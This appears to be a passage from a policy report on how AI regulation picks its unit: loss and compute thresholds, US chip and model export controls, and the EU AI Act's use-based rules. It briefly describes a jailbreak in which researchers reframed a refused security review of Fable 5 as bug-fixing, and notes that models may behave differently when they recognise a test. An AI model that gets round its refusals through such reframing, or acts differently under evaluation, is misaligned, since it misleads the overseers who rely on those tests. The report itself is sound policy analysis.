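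Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also track the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss isn't enough on its own, because they suspect that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They also warn that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, then use them all at once if it ended. They still support the proposal because even an imperfect limit would slow development and could be tightened later.

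That seems right for a voluntary agreement among a few companies that let outsiders check their figures. A law would need a firmer link between loss and harm, because officials would have to explain in court why a model with a loss of 0.68 is dangerous and one with a loss of 0.71 is not.

### Should laws name capabilities?

Capability is more closely tied to danger than either loss or compute. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced models largely assume developers will make them more capable by scaling up pre-training, while companies are turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the American compute thresholds, so a rule based on capability could cover some models that a rule based on compute leaves out. A capability rule could also cover a small model with one dangerous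 skill, such as imitating voices.

President Biden's executive order had a capability-based definition alongside its compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes it in full. It covered large, broadly trained models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. It also counted if someone could "easily" modify it to perform such tasks that well. Both provisions make sense, since safeguards can fail and fine-tuning is cheap.

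But the wording is hard to apply. If a model raises novices' success rate in a simulated weapons task from 10% to 30%, people could reasonably disagree about whether it has "substantially" lowered the barrier. The order left the details of its reporting duty to the Department of Commerce and relied on its compute threshold in the meantime. That threshold was lowered to 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

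Legislators could instead write exact test scores into a law, which would be clearer but would become outdated. In March 2026, the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. A 50% threshold set then would have applied only to an extraordinary model, but by November it would have applied to a leading commercial product. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests putting precise criteria in regulations, which agencies can update, and general descriptions in statutes.

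Late discovery is a more serious problem. A developer can test a model only after training it, and by the time it has results, someone could already steal the weights from its servers, and employees may be using the model. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the one with the lowest loss, 0.225, is the strongest model in use inside the company. A law that applied only once a test had confirmed a dangerous ability would come too late for the security measures that METR's template requires in advance. To meet that requirement, a developer has to forecast the ability from earlier models, using a quantity such as compute or loss.

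A law based on confirmed abilities would also give companies a reason to test carelessly. If a company's duties begin when it discovers that its model can help make a weapon, the easiest way to avoid them is to test briefly, with few tools and few attempts. The company's report would be honest, but it would not show what the model can do. Results may also be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

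Regulators can avoid both problems by combining capability tests with a compute filter. Compute, or a large drop in loss, would trigger the duty to test, so a developer could not escape that duty by examining its model less closely. The test results would then decide which safeguards the model needs. If outside testers made a serious effort and the developer still could not show that the model lacked a dangerous ability, the law would treat the model as having it. This rule would restrict some harmless models unnecessarily, so the list of abilities should be short.

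For models below the compute trigger, officials would still depend on sample tests or user reports. Incident reports could help, though dangerous abilities often cause no recorded harm.

Each capability entry should also record where else the ability is available. If a model that anyone can download can already write convincing fraud emails, requiring the next company to filter them will prevent little fraud. If only two companies have models that can design a new virus, strict rules for both could delay the spread of that ability.

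## Export controls: chips, model weights, access and customers

A government can try to slow the spread of a dangerous ability by restricting exports. Export controls long predate AI, and officials designed them for physical goods that customs officers can inspect, such as machine tools and missile parts. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, model weights, computing time in foreign data centres and, for 18 days in June 2026, foreigners' use of two models.

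### Items, destinations, users and uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. It keeps a list of items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. BIS classified model weights as 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

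Export controls use the item as their unit, but a company can still sell a listed item in much of the world. Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination, the buyer (the end user) and the buyer's purpose (the end use). An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can go to a university in Paris without a licence but not to one in Shanghai. It also needs a licence to go to a Paris data centre owned by a Shanghai company, because the rules depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under American arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

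BIS also lists individual companies that need a licence for most purchases. The unit here is the company, and BIS has had trouble deciding whether to count a listed company's subsidiaries as part of it. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to firms at least half-owned by listed companies, which could otherwise have bought freely. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the extension weeks later, until 9 November 2026. The list also goes out of date if BIS stops adding to it. In July 2026 S&P Global (2026) reported that, according to CSIS, BIS had added no company since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

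BIS can also bypass the lists by notifying one company privately, in writing, that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter.

### Chips and total processing performance

BIS's rules of October 2022 covered chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which calculated as fast as the originals but had slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for connection speed. The main measure is now a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

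TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can do in a second at best, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula has a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. In practice, anyone can take the speed on a data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, and multiply it by the bit length. For the H100, at 16 bits, that gives

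989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its speed by the bit length of the operation. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is the same at both. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest value. California's SB 53 does not adjust for bit length.

BIS controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The limit drops to 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92, because a manufacturer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. The H100's density is about 19, so the lower limit applies, which is why the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the H100 and its successor, the H200, exceed the thresholds almost tenfold.

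A second tier covers slower chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists its conditions: a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to meet neither condition. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9.

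The United States has since relaxed its policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the controls create a 23.6-fold performance gap, which could shrink to 3.54-fold. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, which is also roughly the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's, so the smaller gap is probably what remains once Chinese buyers can get the H200.

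The January policy also tracks customers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must list the intended remote users in China and several other countries, and show that the total TPP of its exports will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

A chip is a good unit for counting because two inspectors will agree on its model number and can look it up before anyone uses the chip to cause harm. But the link between a chip and any harm is indirect, since the same H200 can be used to fold proteins or help write malware, and officials can lose track of it after the first sale.

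Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times more than Taiwan reports sending. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the average unit in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures costs $350,000 to $450,000, which the analysts consider too much for anything but AI hardware. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be very roughly a million chips. Their firm sells supply-chain data and keeps some of its sources private, so the total is hard to check.

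### Model weights, from January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the *AI Diffusion Rule*. It set chip quotas for most countries and created 4E091, the first American export classification for AI model weights. 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, using training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability.

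The unit in the *AI Diffusion Rule* was a set of weights, and BIS treated modified copies more simply than the EU does with its one-third test. The rule made foreign-produced weights subject to American law if a plant using controlled American chips had produced them. A note specified that this included fine-tuned and quantised versions, so a foreign company could not have escaped the control by rounding the weights.

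If a foreign customer was using a cloud provider's machines to train a model that 4E091 would cover, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. This shifted some of the work from the developer, whom BIS might not be able to reach, to a company that could see the training run.

Open-weight models were exempt because, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can practically contain a model after its developer has published it. This reasoning is sound, but it has the awkward consequence that a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one trusted partner abroad but would not have needed one to post them on a public website.

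Closed weights also seldom need to cross a border, because a customer in Brazil can use a model that stays on a server in Virginia. The control would have mattered mainly when a developer copied its weights to a data centre abroad to serve customers there. One exception allowed this for companies from certain allied countries if the facility met set security guidelines. A licence requirement would not have stopped someone from stealing weights, so the security condition may have been the most useful part of the weights control.

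In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, in November 2026. By then, the entry would not have covered most of the year's Claude models because they fell below its threshold.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to advice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In 2009 the agency concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A customer who rented a chip did not receive the chip, its design or its software.

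The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. (Under a recent executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "Artificial Intelligence".) A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to firms based in Macau or a D:5 country. A firm also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips. CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations, shows that licence applicants already had to calculate such sums. In H100s the limit is

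12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or about 95 standard servers of eight chips each. Perkins Coie's conversion of 790,000,000 TPP into roughly 50,000 high-end chips implies the same 15,800 per chip.

BIS has applied TPP totals to several units:

| Rule | Unit | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025 (never enforced) | A country in the middle tier, over a set period | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
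| *AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025 (never enforced) | A customer buying under the exception for small orders, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Remote access rule, 2026 | A data centre, or several linked ones, supplying firms from the listed countries | 12,000,000 | 760 |

The new limit restricts training much more than it restricts running models. Dividing 12,000,000 trillion by 16 bits gives 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, as in the earlier example of a training run, they need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. The same chips could in theory run about 37,000 copies of a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, each writing 40 tokens a second. BIS says it wants to prevent both training and running advanced models, but a firm that already has a good model could run many copies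 of it on 760 chips.

Because the rule counts chips per data centre, it can also miss how many a customer rents in total. A company that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres would have about nine times the limit without any operator exceeding it. It could hardly train one large model across all ten, but it could generate synthetic data or serve its users. If it connected the data centres, they might count as one, because the limit also applies across "linked data centers" that are networked to work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

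An operator that starts supplying Chinese firms above the limit after its chips arrive needs a licence, even if it bought the chips from somebody else. Operators that were already doing so in November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS also set aside its usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so foreign servers with controlled American chips inside are not exempt.

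One BIS exemption depends on the application. It covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees, because BIS considers them less of a threat. To use the exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is doing with the chips. A company could rent 5,000 chips to rank videos and use them at night to train a language model without the operator noticing.

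The rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Asian countries, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If those reports are right, the rule affected the market within about two weeks, probably because it was clear who had to act.

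According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This is probably because the rule applies when a chip is shipped, and a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, wherever its user is. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, had passed the House by mid-November.

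### Two models and every foreign national

Five months before the remote access rule, Commerce had tried to control access to AI models themselves. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, were then a few days old. According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. The concern at this point was a technique, the jailbreak, which Anthropic said also worked on models that had been on sale for months.

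The control that followed applied to products. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. This included foreign employees at its own offices in the United States. The letter did not cover Anthropic's older models.

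The restriction applied to foreign users, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for Americans too.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick changed the unit again, this time to approved customers. A second letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce kept the requirement for Fable 5, although that model had more safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since Fable 5 was open to the public and Mythos 5 was not. On the same day, another developer said that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, and Mayer Brown mentions no letter in that case.

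Commerce ended the control on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The lasting change was a retrained safeguard classifier in one product, Fable 5.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce could control the two models this way only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. American law already has a similar rule for technology. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, that counts as a "deemed export" to China because the engineer has released technology to a foreign person.

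Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is different from exporting the model, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

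The essay expects Commerce to argue that access amounts to release because it lets foreign laboratories extract a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat one. Commerce's argument would be stronger for a customer who had asked for millions of answers than for one who had asked for help with a spreadsheet.

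The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which each answer could be "technology" if it contains information that someone needs to develop a controlled item. Every answer reaches the user, so this would avoid the dispute about release. It would also make the unit a single output. The developer would have to check billions of answers a day for restricted content, such as a working design for a controlled weapon part. Filters already attempt something similar. But Lutnick's letter named whole models, so the theory does not fit what Commerce did.

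Mayer Brown also objects that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that the letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop or produce. The Remote Access Security Act suggests that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power, since the bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had it.

As legal grounds, the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for using that basis to restrict every foreign person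 regardless of country.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global reports that he denied it had been based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He credited the technical assessment to a separate government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said no other department had reviewed the letter because is-informed letters do not need to go through the same process as licence applications. He also told the committee that companies now know BIS can limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. Under that scheme, developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release.

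Kessler explained why the government acted quickly, but its reasons for choosing these two models remain unclear because neither the assessment nor its criteria are public. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to use a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about the government making policy through private letters to individual companies. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the control a week later.

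The November rule rests on firmer legal ground because it attaches the licence to the shipment of a chip, which is clearly an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing limits on physical shipments. The rule applies based on where a firm has its headquarters, not the nationality of its staff, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company but not a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank. A data centre can check who owns a customer much more easily than Anthropic could check its users' passports.

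### Other models with the same abilities

Security specialists objected to both the law and its choice of unit. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter signed by 42 security chiefs, company heads and researchers at firms including Sophos, Adobe and Nvidia. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models can find software flaws and write working exploits, but said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 had comparable abilities. In their view, the control took the best tools away from defenders and did nothing to stop attackers.

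Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs the firm Luta Security, had assessed the research that prompted the control at Anthropic's request. The researchers used code with publicly known or deliberately planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems, they asked it to fix the code instead, then manually turned the results into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris concluded that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that no one could remove this ability without making the models worse at fixing bugs.

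Her account makes the jailbreak sound much less alarming than the response to it suggested. It doesn't establish how dangerous the models were, because a demonstration may not show everything a model can do. "Comparable" may also overstate the other models' abilities. Epoch AI had estimated that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. If Mythos 5 had a similar lead, the control could have delayed attackers' access to the best exploit-writing tools by some months. It would have delayed defenders' access too, and officials would have had to decide which delay mattered more.

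If the danger lay in an ability that several models shared, controlling two named products was bound to leave gaps. Mayer Brown suggests a better tool, the 0Y521 category, where BIS can place a new technology while it works out a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. An entry for AI models could specify technical parameters, such as a success rate at writing working exploits under stated test conditions, and would apply to every American developer whose model met them. Developers could then check before release whether they needed a licence, which Anthropic could not do in June. Officials would still have to choose the tests and update them as models improve. The entry would also do little about Chinese open-weight models, which the open letter describes as only months behind the best American ones.

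## Tracking by application: rules for uses

A use-based rule depends on the purpose an AI system serves. It can impose duties when a bank assesses loans with a language model, but none when a teacher plans lessons with the same model. Under chip export controls, an official can ask what a buyer wants a chip for, but the licence still attaches to the chip. The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of a use-based rule. It sorts AI systems by the uses their providers intend, and has separate duties for general-purpose models.

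### Banned and high-risk uses

The Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban on emotion recognition depends on the setting as much as the software. A program that reads emotions from faces is illegal if an employer uses it on staff, unless the reason is medical or safety-related, but only "high-risk" if a shop uses it on customers.

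High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already require an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

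The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider has in mind, as described in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition. A regulator can therefore classify a system before anyone uses it, but has to rely heavily on the provider's description.

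The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that took effect on 27 July, changed most of the dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ninth ban: sexual images of people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
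| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard only in October 2026.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their provider significantly changes the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one copy is on sale in time, every later copy of the same type and model is also exempt. A vendor could launch a product in November 2027 and, without changing its design, sell it to private companies for years without complying. Officials will have to decide when an updated system is still the same system, a problem that fine-tuning also creates for model registers.

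### A hiring tool, from brochure to register

Suppose a vendor sells employers a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant out of 100 and shows recruiters the top 20. The vendor first compares this purpose with Annex III. The tool falls under the employment entry, which according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard covers recruitment, and in particular placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

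The vendor then looks for an exemption. The Act exempts a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. Meeting one condition is enough, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains, but no system that profiles people can qualify. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, which includes scoring applicants. The Commission's draft treats such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because its scores are still a primary input to the decision.

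Other features of the same product could be classified quite differently, judging by the European Commission's draft examples.

| Feature | Classification | Entry in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | Full |
| Sorts CVs into a searchable database | Listed but exempt | Short |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Listed but exempt | Short |
| Proposes interview times | Listed but exempt | Short |
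| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not listed | None |
| Helps applicants improve their own CVs | Not listed | None |

Sorting is hard to distinguish from ranking. If a recruiter searches the database for "senior accountant" and the software puts the best match first, the exempt sorting feature does much the same job as the high-risk ranking feature.

The vendor must register the ranking tool in the EU database before selling it, even if the tool is exempt. For an exempt tool, the vendor must also document which condition applies and why the tool does not profile anyone, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. The Omnibus removed two fields from the entries for exempt systems: the summary of the vendor's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but a journalist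 or a rejected applicant will see only which exemption the vendor claimed. That is a loss, because vendors classify their own products and outsiders are well placed to notice a doubtful claim.

The database has one entry for each system with a stated purpose, not one for each use. If 400 private employers buy the ranking tool, it still has one entry. Public authorities must also register their own use, so if 12 city councils buy the tool too, they would add 12 more entries. The database doesn't show how many applicants the tool has rejected.

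### Two hundred incidents

Lists like Annex III make most sense if the way people use AI explains harm better than the model does. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, offers evidence for this. She traced more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database from deployment to harm and identified six mechanisms. Because she had not selected those cases at random, she then checked the mechanisms on a random sample of 200.

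Three of the mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems. The other three are unintentional. An AI failure is an error, malfunction or bias. A failure of human oversight happens when the person in charge does not catch the error. Integration harm happens when a system works as intended but does damage where it is deployed.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders did not know enough about the system.

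Her examples show why the categories need different remedies. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test for somebody else, and the software flagged 97% of recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, yet they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. In Chicago, the police installed microphones that detect gunfire. Officers were soon answering about 70 alerts a day, which doubled their dispatches of this kind, and they took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number.

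Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. She warns that rules aimed only at models could fail to cover integration harm and failures of human oversight.

Hoffmann's claim about correlation is weaker than it sounds because she did not measure a correlation. She labelled incidents by mechanism and supports the claim with examples. She also has no figures for how many systems of each kind were in use, so she cannot compare their incident rates. Suppose 10,000 simple scoring tools cause 100 incidents in a year and 50 advanced chatbots cause 40. The simple tools cause most of the incidents, but each chatbot causes 80 times as many on average. Hoffmann notes that most of the misuse incidents in the database involve general-purpose AI, which suggests that broad ability matters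 at least for misuse. The database also depends on journalists, who favour dramatic stories.

Nor can past incidents rule out rare catastrophes. Imagine that since late 2022 there had been a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people. The chance of seeing no such attack by the time Hoffmann published, about three years later, would have been

0.98³ ≈ 94%.

A clean record is therefore almost as likely with this risk as without it, even though the risk would cause an expected 20,000 deaths a year. Nor does a clean record show that the danger is real. Evidence for or against it has to come from capability tests and near misses, such as the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which a simple scoring tool could not have carried out.

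Hoffmann's warning about model-based rules does not depend on frequencies, so these objections do not undermine it. Even a perfect test of the gunfire detector's accuracy would not have shown that the police would answer other calls more slowly. But a list of uses can also miss such cases if its drafters did not think of them. Here is how the AI Act would probably treat some of her examples if they happened in the EU.

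| Case | Mechanism | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| An Arkansas algorithm wrongly cut disabled people's hours of home care | AI failure | High-risk: access to public benefits |
| ETS's voice checks | Human oversight | Arguable: the list covers some exam monitoring and some biometric identification |
| Starbucks scheduled shifts by expected customer numbers, which gave staff unpredictable hours | Integration | Probably not listed, unless the software also judged individual workers |
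| Chicago's gunfire detector | Integration | Probably not listed |
| Amazon's search ranked vaccine misinformation above accurate products | Integration | Not listed |
| Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Harm by design | Banned since 2 December 2026 |

The Annex III list covers failures that affect access to jobs and benefits well, but it covers integration harm badly. Hoffmann recommends that organisations assess the impact of each use before they adopt a system. These assessments would catch more of these cases than the list does, but only if the duty applied to unlisted uses.

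### Why regulate uses

The simplest argument for tracking by application is that harm happens where people use a system. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a careful driver taking a large pickup truck through town at 10 miles an hour with a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. The Fiat is more dangerous, even though the truck is more powerful. Similarly, a small model that screens patients can do more damage than a huge one that is never used outside a laboratory.

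Frazier and Reddie propose judging whether a model suits a use mainly by its training data. For example, a medical model trained on records from North American hospitals may be unreliable in rural African clinics. Developers would disclose what their data covers, where it came from and how old it is, and an industry body or government centre would rate the model for particular uses, much as video games get age ratings. Compute would remain a secondary trigger for closer scrutiny. The scheme fits specialised models well but chatbots badly, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has some data about nearly everything, and a rating would have to cover thousands of uses.

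Another argument is that existing law already covers many uses. An employer that discriminates breaks the law whether it used AI or a spreadsheet. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the British government built its policy on this idea. A 2022 policy paper stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and ministers asked existing regulators to apply common principles in their own sectors. A financial regulator already knows how banks decide on loans, so it can question a bad decision without knowing much about the model behind it.

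The government acknowledged that regulators might contradict one another or duplicate work, and the Alan Turing Institute found that they lacked AI expertise and resources. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a parliamentary committee on AI, complained that the plan did nothing about AI development where no regulator existed. By early 2024 ministers had moved towards that view, accepting that the most capable systems might need binding rules. Labour won that year's election after promising such rules, but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. Ritchie and colleagues propose a new regulator for the most advanced AI development, along with updated laws on discrimination and AI agents. Combining the two is more convincing than doing either alone, because a sector regulator has no reason to look at a model until somebody in its sector uses it.

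### Systems with no single purpose

Rules based on intended purpose fit general chatbots poorly, since a provider may intend its chatbot for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

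Suppose a manager at a firm of 30 people pastes 60 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot is doing the same job as the registered ranking tool. If its provider sells it as suitable for any task, the draft makes the provider responsible. If the provider has clearly ruled out hiring, the firm has probably changed the intended purpose. That would make the firm the provider of a high-risk system, and it would have to write documentation and file a database entry. Few managers will know this, and the use will not appear in the database.

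The firm also cannot retrain the model if the chatbot has learned to rank women lower. It can remove names from the CVs or stop using the chatbot. The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and technical access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the manager's firm would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

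That is a reason to give the developer duties too, not to drop the deployer's. The deploying firm has information the developer lacks. If the chatbot shortlists 18% of men and 12% of women with similar qualifications, the difference will be in the firm's hiring records, and the firm can act on it the same day.

Leicht goes further in *AI Is Not A Product*, arguing that governments should stop treating AI as a product. In his view, regulators applying product rules consider one harm at a time and cannot weigh it against benefits elsewhere, although the same abilities that make a model a good tutor can also help a criminal. He expects more autonomous agents to make it harder to tell who used a system for what. He argues that product rules also miss models that a developer runs internally and effects that build up across many products. For example, smartphones may have harmed teenagers' mental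 health without any one phone or app being to blame. He would rather regulate inputs such as compute, and the companies that build advanced AI.

The argument about trade-offs is more persuasive against broad liability for developers than against Annex III. The main attraction of regulating uses is that a rule for hiring tools does not affect an AI tutor. Regulating uses is less helpful against criminals, who do not declare their purpose. Leicht is right about internal models. The Act covers some systems that a company builds for its own use, but AI research is not on the Annex III list, so a developer could run a dangerous research model without operating what the Act calls a high-risk system.

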